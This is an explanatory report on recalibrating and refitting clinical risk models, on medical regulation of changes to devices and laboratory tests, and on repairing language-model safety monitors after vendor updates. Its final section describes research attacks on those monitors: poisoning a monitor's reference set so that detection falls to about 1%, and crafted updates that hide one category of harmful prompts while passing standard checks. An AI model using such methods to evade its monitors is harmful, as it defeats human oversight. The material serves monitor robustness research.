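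A replacement model can also be wrong from the start. EuroSCORE II came out in 2012, and *Dynamics in cardiac surgery* (van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019. Actual deaths were between 50% and 95% of the predicted number, depending on the quarter. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* (2026) found the opposite error at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level, with 1.9 to 4.3 times as many deaths as predicted in each year from 2019 to 2025. Neither study found that the error grew steadily, so these look more like differences between places than drift. A hospital therefore has to check even a recent model on its own patients.

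### Four sizes of update

Many risk models are logistic regressions, like the semantic entropy probes. With an intercept α and a coefficient β for each predictor x, the formula is:

LP = α + β₁x₁ + … + β_q x_q

risk = 1 / (1 + exp(−LP)).

LP stands for linear predictor, and q is the number of predictors. Van Calster, Van Hoorde and colleagues (2017), in *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, set out a ladder of updates. For a model with two possible outcomes, it looks like this:

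| Update | New linear predictor | Numbers to estimate | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the intercept | a + LP | 1 | Old predictions and outcomes |
| Change the intercept and slope | a + b × LP | 2 | Old predictions and outcomes |
| Re-estimate the coefficients (refit) | New α and β for each predictor | q + 1 | Every predictor and outcome for each patient |
| Add m predictors | As above, with m more terms | q + m + 1 | The same, plus the new predictors |

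Adding a to the intercept multiplies every patient's odds by e^a. This can be enough to repair a model. In *Factors Associated with Hospital Length of Stay After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* (2026), EuroSCORE II predicted about 31 deaths at one hospital, where 44 patients died. The best-fitting slope was 1.008, almost exactly the ideal 1, and the intercept correction was 0.385. Adding 0.385 to every linear predictor would multiply the odds by 1.47 and remove most of the error. It wouldn't improve the AUROC, which was only 0.694.

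The slope b corrects predictions that are too extreme or too moderate. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024), in *Perioperative risk scores*, give the example of a model that predicts nearly 100% for patients whose real risk is 75%, and nearly 0% for those whose real risk is 25%. If the predictions are 95% and 5%, a slope of 0.37 changes them to 75% and 25%. This is the same correction as dividing a language model's logits by 2.7 on a question with two options.

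Like the shifted and stretched monitor scores earlier, predictions keep their ranking under both of these updates, as long as b is positive. For a decision with a single cut-off t, both updates amount to moving the threshold, because the updated risk exceeds t exactly when

LP > (ln(t/(1 − t)) − a) / b.

Refitting a model can change how it ranks patients by risk. Sometimes this is necessary, because a single correction for all patients can't fix errors that differ between them. In *Dynamic prediction modeling approaches for cardiac surgery*, Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2013) found that the effect of an urgent operation on risk stayed fairly stable over time, while poor heart function and surgery on the aorta in the chest became less dangerous than the old model implied.

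### A lung surgery model, updated three ways

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, tried the first three updates on Eurolung1, a European model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery. They used data from 1,085 patients at a Beijing hospital, 91 of whom had complications. The last two rows of the table are worked examples for a 70-year-old man who has none of the listed diseases and whose predicted lung function after surgery is 70%. They assume that the sex coefficient applies to men.

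| | Original | New intercept | New intercept and slope | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Patient's sex | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | 0.906 |
| Age, per year | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Lung function, per point | −0.015 | −0.015 | −0.020 | −0.028 |
| Coronary artery disease | 0.231 | 0.231 | 0.309 | 0.365 |
| Cerebrovascular disease | 0.371 | 0.371 | 0.497 | 1.449 |
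| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| Extended resection | 0.514 | 0.514 | 0.689 | 0.898 |
| Open surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |
| Example risk, keyhole surgery | 23% | 14% | 15% | 14% |
| Example risk, open surgery | 33% | 21% | 26% | 6% |

Lowering the intercept by 0.654 roughly halves everyone's odds of a complication. For a surgeon who acts on any risk above 10%, this has the same effect as keeping the original model and raising the cut-off to 17.6%. In the next column, the slope multiplies every coefficient by about 1.34. The AUROC should be identical in the first three columns, so the difference of 0.001 must come from rounding or another detail of the calculation.

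All three updates passed a standard test of calibration that the original model had failed. Refitting also raised the AUROC slightly, but it reversed the sign of the coefficient for open surgery, which raises the example patient's risk from 23% to 33% in the original model but lowers it from 14% to 6% in the refitted one. Only 25 patients had open surgery, and at the average complication rate about two of them would have had a complication. The coefficient for chronic kidney disease grew tenfold based on only five patients. Huang and colleagues don't describe a separate test set for the updated models, so even the small gain in AUROC may come from fitting chance patterns in the patients used for refitting.

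### Choosing the smallest update the data justify

Closed testing is a procedure for choosing between these updates. Vergouwe and colleagues developed it for models with two outcomes, and Van Calster and colleagues extended it to three or more in their 2017 paper. It compares the refitted model with successively larger repairs, using

D = 2 × (ln L(refitted) − ln L(simpler)),

where L is the probability that a model gives to the outcomes that actually happened. A refitted model always fits its own data at least as well, so D has to be larger than chance would explain. The steps are:

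1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If D isn't significant, keep the original and stop.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with one that has only a new intercept. If D isn't significant, change only the intercept and stop.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with one that has a new intercept and slope. If D isn't significant, use those. If it is, refit.

For the lung surgery model, which has eight predictors, D would have to exceed 16.9, 15.5 and 14.1 at the three steps to be significant at the 5% level. If the original model is still correct, the procedure stops at the first step about 95% of the time, which limits needless updates.

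The procedure selected refitting when Van Calster and colleagues applied it to M4, a model for pregnancies that doctors couldn't locate by ultrasound. M4 uses two measurements of a pregnancy hormone to estimate the probabilities that such a pregnancy has failed, is developing normally in the womb, or is ectopic (growing outside the womb). Its developers had data on only 197 women, 12 of them with ectopic pregnancies. The researchers updated it with later patients from the same London hospital and with patients from another one. The table shows the Brier scores (lower is better), corrected for testing on the same patients.

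| Update | Same hospital (1,422 women) | Other hospital (873 women) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.172 | 0.286 |
| Intercepts | 0.165 | 0.278 |
| Intercepts and slopes | 0.158 | 0.267 |
| Refitting | 0.157 | 0.266 |
| Refitting with a second hormone added | 0.150 | 0.262 |

At the last step, D was 20.2 at one hospital and 22.8 at the other, both above the significance threshold of 6.0. Yet refitting improved the Brier score by only 0.001 over new intercepts and slopes. In large samples, the test can detect improvements that hardly matter in practice. Van Calster and colleagues argue that refitting was still worthwhile because it gave individual women more accurate risk estimates. Adding the second hormone, progesterone, helped more than refitting alone.

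The researchers also had enough data to refit safely. They recommend at least 10 cases of the rarest outcome per coefficient, and preferably 20. Each hospital had more than 120 ectopic pregnancies for six coefficients, or about 21 per coefficient. The lung surgery study had 11 complications per coefficient.

With three outcomes, recalibration can change how a model ranks patients. M4 has one linear predictor for failed pregnancies and another for ectopic ones, and recalibration adjusts them differently. At the first hospital, new intercepts and slopes raised the AUROC for ectopic versus normal pregnancies from 0.89 to 0.91. So an operator whose monitor sorts answers into three classes, such as right, wrong and abstained, can't assume that recalibration preserves the ranking.

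### Frequent updates from few deaths

A hospital that keeps a model for years has to choose a policy for updating it repeatedly. Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021), in *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, compared five such policies for a model predicting death within a year of a lung transplant. They built the model from 2,853 US patients who had transplants between 2007 and 2009, then followed 10,948 patients from 2010 to 2015. Over that time, the death rate fell from 17.8% to 13.2%. They tested each updated version on the next group of patients.

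| Policy | Brier score, quarterly updates | AUROC, quarterly updates | Brier score, updates every two years | AUROC, updates every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.118 | 0.603 | 0.118 | 0.603 |
| Change the intercept | 0.113 | 0.605 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Change the intercept and slope | 0.113 | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.605 |
| Closed testing | 0.116 | 0.575 | 0.114 | 0.602 |
| Refit | 0.118 | 0.570 | 0.114 | 0.601 |

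The paper's conclusion that any updating beat none is too generous to quarterly refitting. Refitting had the same overall Brier score as never updating, with no statistically significant difference, and a lower AUROC. Its predictions were also far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.02. Each quarter had only about 60 deaths for estimating 15 numbers, or four deaths per number. One predictor records a large rise in creatinine (a sign of kidney trouble), but no patient had one in seven of the 24 quarters, so the data from those quarters couldn't show its effect.

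Closed testing didn't fully prevent this. It kept the current model in 12 quarters, changed the intercept or slope in seven, and refitted the model in five. Its calibration slope was 0.12, probably because of those five refits. The procedure tests whether a refitted model fits the current data significantly better, but not whether there are enough data to estimate every coefficient well.

Refitting matched recalibration once each update used eight quarters of data, which included about 480 deaths, but it never did better. Recalibration worked about as well with one quarter of data as with eight.

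The gains were modest. Giving every patient the average risk of 13.2% would have scored 0.115, and the model did slightly worse than that before recalibration and slightly better after it. The model's AUROC was about 0.60, so its predictions contained little information for recalibration to use.

The study also gave every policy unrealistically recent data. It updated the model on one quarter's patients and tested it on the next quarter's, but one-year survival can't be known until the year is over. A real transplant service would have to update on older data. An operator who can grade a language model's answers within days faces a shorter delay.

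Yearly recalibration also held up at a Manchester heart surgery unit. In *Comparing Predictive Performance of Time Invariant and Time Variant Clinical Prediction Models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues compared it with a Bayesian model on 7,749 operations from 2012 to 2019. The Bayesian model adjusted its existing coefficients after every patient, giving less weight to earlier patients. The two were about equally well calibrated, but the Bayesian model was better at ranking patients by risk, with an overall AUROC of 0.778. The worst model, which assumed that the 2009 to 2011 trend in risk would continue in a straight line, overstated risk and had an AUROC of 0.686. Extrapolating past drift may therefore be riskier than waiting for new outcomes.

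### Updating a model that has not drifted

Every update replaces old estimates with new ones that contain their own random error. In *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* (2023), Tanner, Keogh and colleagues simulated updating a model with no drift to correct. They kept the event rate at 5% a year and updated the model each quarter by recalibration, refitting or Bayesian methods. All of these methods left the calibration intercept and slope further from their ideal values than not updating did.

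By a rough calculation, a quarterly update in one version of the simulation doubles the random error in the baseline risk and corrects nothing. The original model used 10,000 people followed for a year, who would have about 500 events. The update used about the same number of people followed for three months, who would have about 125. The relative standard error of a rate estimated from n events is about 1/√n, which is 4.5% for 500 events and 9% for 125. With only 20 events, it would be 22%.

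When the event rate fell from 5% to 2%, calibration got worse every quarter without updating, but all the quarterly updating methods kept it close to ideal. Simple recalibration was less successful when the researchers introduced a new treatment. In the version with new patients each month, the calibration intercept (ideally zero) was between −0.58 and −1.18 with no updating, between −0.25 and −0.33 with recalibration, and within 0.02 of zero with refitting or Bayesian updating. Recalibration could lower the average predicted risk, but it couldn't give treated patients a lower predicted risk than untreated ones.

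Even real drift can reverse before an update takes effect. Tanner and colleagues also updated a model of death from COVID-19, using the health records of a million people in the UK. They recalibrated it on data from August to October 2020, then tested it on the following three months, which included the winter wave. The recalibrated model had a calibration intercept of 3.16, so there were roughly 24 times as many deaths as it predicted, while the original model underpredicted by a factor of only about 1.8. The refitted model, which could also use regional case rates, was almost perfectly calibrated in those three months, but the original had the best calibration intercept of all in the next period. An operator who moved a monitor's threshold after every alarm could make the same mistake on a host like DeepInfra, whose copy of Kimi K2 kept changing.

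### Deciding when to update

The reporting guideline *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* repeats earlier advice that researchers should measure a model's performance in new data before updating it.

In practice, the timing of updates often depends on funding. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues point out in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) that EuroSCORE was replaced only after 13 years, while the developers of QRISK, a British model of heart disease risk, update it every year. A fixed schedule can still leave a model wrong for months. Jenkins and colleagues propose monitoring predictions continuously and using the results to decide when and how to update.

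They also consider models that change with every new patient, but these have their own drawbacks. Someone whose health hasn't changed could get a different risk from one day to the next. Each version would also be used for only one new patient before it was replaced, so testers would have to evaluate the updating system as a whole. Such frequent changes may be impractical where a regulator has to approve them.

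*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) likewise recommends responding to periods of rapid drift instead of only updating every year or two. Schnellinger and colleagues describe a later method by Davis's group that tracks the calibration curve over time, signals when the model needs an update, and selects a sample of data for the update. The selection matters because cases from before a sudden change would dilute the correction.

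Researchers have also built models that monitor and update themselves. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes one for patients in hospital with COVID-19 that uses the most recent 2,000 patients for each update. Using fewer patients would let the model follow changes faster but might make the fit unreliable, while using more would include patients treated under conditions that no longer apply.

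Testing a model and refitting it require different numbers of cases. For testing, Andueza, Villoslada-Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from drops*, advise researchers to decide how precisely they want to measure performance and then calculate the sample size needed for that precision. The traditional rule of thumb, which appears in both papers by Van Calster and colleagues, is at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. Van Dijk and colleagues used three-month periods for their Dutch data so that each would contain about 100 deaths.

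With 100 events, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of observed to predicted events runs from about 18% below the estimate to 22% above it. That is narrow enough to detect EuroSCORE's threefold error but not a drift of 10%. With 25 events, the interval runs from 32% below to 48% above. For the hospital assistant, the events are wrong answers. The 1,400 graded answers needed to measure its monitor's detection rate would contain about 140 wrong ones, also enough for a basic check of calibration.

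## How do medical regulators and laboratories decide what a change requires?

Regulators in the US and Europe mostly ask whether a change could affect a medical device's safety, performance or purpose, and they let manufacturers get some changes approved in advance. US laboratories follow a simpler rule, which is to recheck their instruments every six months and after certain listed events, even if nobody expects a problem. Neither approach works well for a language model that its vendor can change at any time. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked the public how device makers should handle such changes.

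The statistical methods for repairing a risk model help only once someone has decided to check it. Device and laboratory rules specify when a check is required and who must produce the evidence. These rules may not apply to the hospital's drug assistant, because whether they do depends largely on the use its maker intends, but the hospital still has to make the same decisions.

### Approving changes in advance

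By default, a US manufacturer needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, or a major change to its intended use. This process is slow for software that developers want to retrain every few months. Since December 2022, US law has therefore let the FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission.

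The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what such a plan should contain. The FDA issued a new version of this guidance in August 2025, and *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the new version. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that uses an approved plan must follow that plan exactly.

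The first part, the description of modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA wants a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data to improve accuracy or accepting images from another make of camera. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. Every planned change must stay within the device's intended use.

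The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make each change. It has four components:

- Data: where new cases will come from, how experts will determine the right answers, and how the manufacturer will keep test cases away from the people training the model.
- Retraining: which parts of the model may change, and what triggers retraining, such as a set amount of new data or signs of drift.
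- Testing: the measures, statistical tests and pass marks, all fixed in advance.
- Release: how users will learn about the change, how the manufacturer will monitor the new version, and whether it has a plan for going back to the old one.

If the retrained model fails and the manufacturer can't resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record the result and not implement the change. It may repeat the test only if an investigation traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Without that limit, a manufacturer could keep testing until the model passed by chance. A model with a 20% chance of passing each test by luck would pass at least one of five independent tests 67% of the time.

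The third part is the impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others. The combined effect matters because small losses can add up. Suppose an alarm detects 90% of emergencies, and the manufacturer accepts any new version that detects at most two percentage points fewer than the last one. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass, leaving the detection rate at 82.5%. The FDA asks manufacturers to compare each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Under the same two-point limit, the second update would fail the comparison with the original because the total loss would be three points.

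### One alarm, two changes

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that works much like an uncertainty-based monitor. It analyses signals such as heart rhythm and blood pressure and sounds when a patient becomes unstable. The approved plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the detection rate stays within a set margin of the original model's.

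The FDA does not specify the numbers. Suppose the original model detects 90% of cases and the margin is three percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new version detects more than 87%. If the new version detects 895 of 1,000 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate starts at 87.6%, and it passes. If it detects 358 of 400, the rate is still 89.5%, but the interval starts at 86.5%, and it fails. Both calculations treat the original's 90% as known exactly. In the FDA's first scenario, the retrained model gives significantly fewer false alarms and its detection rate stays within the margin. The manufacturer updates the labelling, informs users, documents the change and releases the model without a new submission.

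In the second scenario, the false-alarm and detection rates stay the same after retraining, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it begins and wants to add this to the device's approved uses. That requires a new submission, because doctors would start relying on predictions that the plan has no method for testing. The hospital tested its monitor only for flagging doubtful answers, so it would be in a similar position if it started using the monitor to decide which answers nurses could act on without checking.

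A manufacturer can also break its plan while making a change that the plan allows. In another FDA example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for determining the right answer), so it also needs a new submission. The hospital could have the same problem if pharmacists graded the old assistant's answers and a second language model graded the new one's. The hospital couldn't tell whether a difference in the monitor's measured performance came from the monitor or from the grading.

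If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can go to court to seize it or stop its sale. Amending the plan usually requires a new submission, so the manufacturer can't simply loosen a pass mark after seeing the results.

The pass marks in the alarm example apply to performance at the operating point, not to AUROC. They would have blocked the worst update that Shire and Kim tested, which multiplied a probe's false alarms. A pass mark for AUROC alone would probably have allowed that update.

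### When the vendor makes the change

A change control plan works best when the manufacturer decides what changes and when. A company that builds a device on another vendor's language model doesn't control either, so it would struggle to describe the next update in advance or to promise that the update will stay within set limits.

The FDA raised this problem in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper published on 18 August 2026. The paper is not guidance and changes no policy, and the FDA hasn't said whether it already has the legal powers to carry out its ideas. The law firm Covington (2026) notes that the FDA would hold the device's manufacturer responsible for evaluating the finished product, and that the FDA asks how manufacturers could detect and respond to updates by the model's developer.

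An FDA discussion paper describes an approach in which a manufacturer would test its device on a set of benchmarks before approval and repeat them after a change. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), one of the ten proposed areas covers uncertainty, and false confidence about contested or outdated information would count as a safety failure. Because the tests would apply to the device as users get it, a manufacturer that built an uncertainty-based monitor into its device would presumably have to retest the device and monitor together if the FDA adopted this approach.

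The FDA also asks whether it should accept less certainty before approval in return for more monitoring afterwards. This monitoring could include repeated benchmarks, checks for drift, and independent clinicians reviewing samples of real outputs. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices approved, strongly favours this trade. It argues that a study before approval covers only one version of a model, often months before launch, while monitoring can catch failures nobody could have predicted. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, is more sceptical that the FDA will make this trade, because earlier FDA guidance allowed a similar one and the agency has been reluctant to make it.

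Innolitics is right that a study of one version can't cover the next, but monitoring after approval is a good substitute only if the monitors keep working. The FDA asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring. If such an agent relied on the confidence of the model inside the device, a vendor's update could change both the device's answers and the score meant to catch its errors.

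Lenz also identifies a gap in the current rules. Under the quality regulation that took effect in February 2026, a design change after a device's release triggers new verification. But the performance of generative AI may drift without a design change, and the rule would not prompt a new test. The same problem can occur when a vendor makes an update without telling the manufacturer.

Two proposals would help manufacturers deal with changes to models that other companies develop. Innolitics suggested in 2024 that manufacturers rerun a fixed performance test every night, and it now advises them to negotiate fixed model versions and advance notice of changes. In its paper, the FDA suggests a voluntary, confidential file in which a model's developer would describe its architecture, training data and known failures, along with any commitment to announce updates. The FDA admits that developers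 have little incentive to disclose this. Announcements alone would be an improvement, since most of the providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied don't publish which version each model name points to. By contrast, US device makers generally must give each new version of a device its own identifier.

The FDA took comments until 19 October and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, a news report from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Other countries may also adopt change control plans. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to do so.

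### Two tests in Europe

In the European Union, private organisations called notified bodies certify most medical devices that use AI. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer needs its notified body's approval for changes that could affect a certified device's safety, its performance or the conditions for using it. The regulation also lets devices certified under the previous law stay on sale during a transition period, but only if there are no "significant changes" to their design or intended purpose.

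Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the Act's requirements for such systems. A change counts as substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6*, an account of guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, explains that a substantial modification under the AI Act is not automatically a significant change under device law, so a manufacturer has to apply both tests. Suppose an update stops the hospital's assistant from recording which answers the monitor flagged. The quality of the answers, which would matter most under device law, might not change. But the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs,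 so the update could still count as a substantial modification.

Both laws allow for changes specified in advance. Under the AI Act, a planned change to a system that keeps learning isn't substantial if the original technical documentation clearly specified it and the first conformity assessment covered it. RAPS reports that the coordination group says such changes shouldn't count as changes to the certified device under device law either. This approach is close to the American plan. It offers little help with a vendor's unannounced update, because the original documentation doesn't specify it.

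The AI Act's test doesn't yet apply to most medical devices. Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices* gives 2 August 2027 as the original start date for them. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed changing how the Act applies to these devices, but the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that a political agreement on 7 May 2026 to amend the Act contained no exemption for them. The amendments would move the start date to August 2028, according to RAPS, but had not been formally adopted at the time of its report. Either date leaves manufacturers some time to include their planned changes in the first assessment.

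Updates can also bring older products under the Act. Taylor Wessing's *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* explains that high-risk systems already in use before the start date don't have to comply until their design changes significantly. A company might put off a useful update to avoid new obligations.

### How laboratories decide

Clinical laboratories have a similar problem with machines that measure, say, blood glucose. A machine may keep printing plausible numbers after its readings have shifted, much as a frozen monitor keeps producing scores.

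Laboratories use the word "calibration" differently from statisticians. They calibrate an instrument by adjusting it until its readings match the known values of reference materials, which is more like resetting a monitor's threshold. *Calibration verification* is a separate step, equivalent to retesting a monitor. CMS, the US agency that oversees clinical laboratories, defines it as measuring materials of known concentration in the same way as patient samples to confirm that the readings are still right.

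The federal regulation on this, eCFR's *§ 493.1255 Standard*, requires calibration verification at least once every six months. It is also due whenever one of these things happens:

- The laboratory completely changes the reagents (the chemicals a test uses), unless it can show that new batches don't affect its results.
- It carries out major maintenance or replaces a critical part that may influence the test.
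- Its control samples show an unusual trend or shift, or go outside their limits, and other attempts to find and fix the problem fail.
- Its own schedule calls for more frequent checks.

Each verification has to cover at least a minimal or zero value, a middle value and one near the top of the instrument's range. The laboratory has to calibrate the instrument if the results are outside its limits. Laboratories therefore retest first and adjust only if the retest fails or the manufacturer's schedule requires it. This order makes sense for risk models too, since updating one that hasn't drifted can make it worse.

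Medical regulators and laboratories require more evidence for bigger changes. A new batch of reagent usually needs only a check, but a laboratory that modifies an FDA-cleared test has to establish the test's performance again, including its accuracy and precision, before it reports any patient's results. By that standard, replacing the hospital's language model with a new release looks more like modifying the test than using a new batch of reagent.

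### Why a list differs from a judgement

The rules differ in what someone has to know before deciding to act.

| Rule | What someone has to decide | What follows if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Could the change significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is it a major change in intended use? | A new submission, unless an approved plan covers the change |
| EU device law | Could the change affect safety, performance or conditions of use? | Approval by the notified body |
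| EU AI Act | Was the change unplanned, and does it affect compliance or the intended purpose? | A new conformity assessment |
| US laboratory rule | Have six months passed, or has a listed event happened? | Calibration verification |

The first three rows require someone to predict a change's effects. For the laboratory rule, staff mostly need to check whether an event has happened, which they can do without knowing whether it did any harm.

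That difference matters for language models because people are bad at predicting which updates will harm a monitor. An engineer could reasonably have judged the Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 base models too similar to need a retest, yet that update tripled the false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's probe. A rule requiring a retest after every new release would have caught this without relying on the engineer's judgment.

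A list also puts the burden of proof on the laboratory. A laboratory that wants to skip verification after a reagent change needs data showing that new batches have no effect, not just an expectation that they won't. Inspectors can easily enforce a list by comparing the dates of major repairs with the dates of verifications. It is much harder for them to show that a manufacturer's judgement about "significant" effects was unreasonable.

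Retesting after every update can waste work. Suppose one update in ten damages the hospital's monitor, and a retest takes 1,400 graded answers. For every damaging update it found, the hospital would grade an average of 12,600 answers for the nine harmless updates. The exemption for reagent batches suggests a compromise, in which good evidence from a check that takes less work can replace the full retest.

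Lists also omit whatever their writers didn't think of, so the laboratory rule doesn't depend on them alone. Its six-month checks limit how long an unlisted problem can last, but if a vendor changed a model at a random time and nobody noticed, they would take three months on average to find the problem. Control samples can reveal it much sooner, because laboratories run them regularly alongside patients' samples.

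The hospital could use a fixed set of questions as its control samples, but someone would have to regrade the assistant's answers after every update. Laboratories don't have this problem because a control sample's glucose concentration doesn't depend on the machine that measures it.

### Taking a model out of use

Change rules can keep a bad version from being released, but they do less to remove one already in use. The FDA suggests that manufacturers consider criteria or a plan for rolling back an update, and asks how they would respond to unexpected performance problems, but it leaves the details to them. For example, a manufacturer could commit to restoring the previous version if the detection rate fell below 87%. But a hospital that rents its assistant may be unable to go back because the vendor has already withdrawn the old model. Its only options are then to fix the monitor or do without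 it.

A hospital may have to act before the manufacturer or regulator does. In April 2020, the University of Michigan hospital's committee for clinical AI decided to switch off a widely used alarm from the software company Epic that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. COVID-19 had changed the hospital's mix of patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and the model was raising false alarms. Finlayson and colleagues described the case in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021.

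A change in the patients caused that failure, so a rule triggered only by software changes wouldn't have prompted a review. It probably helped that the alarm failed by sounding too often, since the hospital might have taken much longer to notice if it had stopped sounding.

Detecting failures that have no obvious signs takes deliberate monitoring, and regulators are still working out what that should involve. In 2025, the FDA asked for ideas on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use. A Mondaq article about the request gives the example of combining automatic data-drift alerts with periodic reviews by radiologists.

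A model can also become unacceptable without drifting. A widely used equation for estimating kidney function from a blood test gave Black patients an estimate about 16% higher than other patients of the same age and sex with the same test result. A higher estimate could make kidney disease look milder and delay treatment. In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended that US laboratories switch to a version refitted without race. The objection was to the use of race as an input, so recalibrating the equation couldn't have resolved it.

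The kidney equation was easier to retire than EuroSCORE because a replacement was ready, while EuroSCORE had none for 13 years. A hospital without a second monitor can still switch off a failing monitor if it has another safeguard, such as enough pharmacists to check every answer.

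## Which repairs work on a language-model monitor?

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold using cases from the updated model. For probes that flag harmful prompts, this restores the target false-positive rate. It can also work for an entropy monitor, but someone has to grade the new model's answers first. Realigning or refitting a probe can restore its ranking of cases, but the probe then needs a new threshold. If an update has erased the signal, the operator has to find a different one.

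### Resetting the threshold

To test this repair, Shire and Kim left each probe unchanged, ran 1,000 benign prompts through the updated model, and used their scores to set a new threshold with a target false-positive rate of 1%. Across the nine first-phase tests, the false-positive rate averaged between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target when they reused the prompts that had set the old threshold, and between 0.96 and 1.02 times with new prompts. Those tests include the Mistral update that had raised the rate from 1% to 15%. The repair needs no new labels, but the operator must have kept the prompts, because the old scores alone are not enough.

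Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the detection rate. On the Aegis prompts, the Mistral probe caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update, 79% after the update, when it was flagging too much, and 35% after the reset. In the seven tests that didn't involve Mistral, detection after the reset was close to its old level or above it. A reset only changes the trade-off between detection and false alarms, so it can't repair a loss in the monitor's ability to rank harmful prompts above harmless ones.

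An entropy monitor that flags wrong answers needs a reference set of right answers from the new model. Suppose the hospital reruns 1,000 questions that its old assistant answered correctly, but doesn't grade the new assistant's answers. If 30 of them are wrong, those 30 will tend to have the highest doubt scores and push the threshold up. With the normal curves used earlier, the threshold that flags 10 of the 1,000 answers would be 3.04 instead of 2.326. The real false-positive rate would then be 0.12% instead of the intended 1%, and the detection rate would be 29% instead of 57%. The hospital would have to grade about 1,100 new answers to collect 1,000 right ones if one in ten is wrong.

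An attacker can exploit the same weakness. Shire and Kim added harmful prompts with very high scores to the 1,000 reference prompts. Five or ten of them, depending on the test, were enough to cut detection by at least ten percentage points. With ten, the repaired probes caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts in all nine tests, because ten top-scoring prompts in a set of 1,000 are enough to push a 1% threshold above every benign prompt's score. The operator therefore has to control who can add to the reference set.

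The reference cases also have to resemble the ones the monitor will receive. In an anonymous 2026 submission that Shire and Kim cite, resetting a threshold on benign inputs from a different population left the false-positive rate off target. Live traffic comes from the right population, but it mixes benign and harmful prompts. Resetting on traffic kept false positives at 0.98 to 1.09 times the target when the share of harmful prompts held steady at 1%. When that share rose to 25%, the probes caught only 4% to 7% of harmful prompts.

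A new threshold also cannot undo an update that hides one kind of harm. Shire and Kim built updates that lowered the scores of a single category of harmful prompts. For one of the three categories they targeted, three of five attempts cut detection by at least ten points even after the threshold was reset, without triggering the label-free check or the AUROC check. Testing on a separate set of 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss. But the researchers designed that check after seeing the attacks, and nobody has tested it against an attacker who knows about it.

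### Remapping scores to probabilities

Some monitors report the chance that an answer is wrong, and an update can make those probabilities inaccurate. Logistic scaling fits a new curve to graded answers:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × score))).

This is the intercept-and-slope update that medical statisticians use, applied to a doubt score. In the hospital example, with one answer in ten wrong, the intercept a is −5.32 and the slope b is 2.5, so an answer that scores 2.326 has a 62% chance of being wrong. If an update lowers every score by 0.5, a has to rise to −4.07, and an answer with the same score then has an 85% chance of being wrong.

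Probabilities may need remapping even when the threshold still works. Suppose an update cuts the error rate to 2% without changing the score distributions of right and wrong answers. The correct a is then −7.02, and a score of 2.326 means only a 23% chance of error. The detection and false-positive rates at the old threshold stay the same. If the hospital uses the monitor only to route questions to a pharmacist, it could keep the threshold, but if nurses see the probabilities, it needs a new curve.

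Temperature scaling, which divides the model's logits by a number T, acts before the monitor calculates its score, so it can repair some damage that logistic scaling can't. If an update doubled every logit, a T of 2 would restore the old token entropies and their ranking, and sampling the ten answers at twice the old temperature would restore their variety. Real updates are rarely this simple, and sampling at a high temperature can also produce errors that the assistant would never make in normal use.

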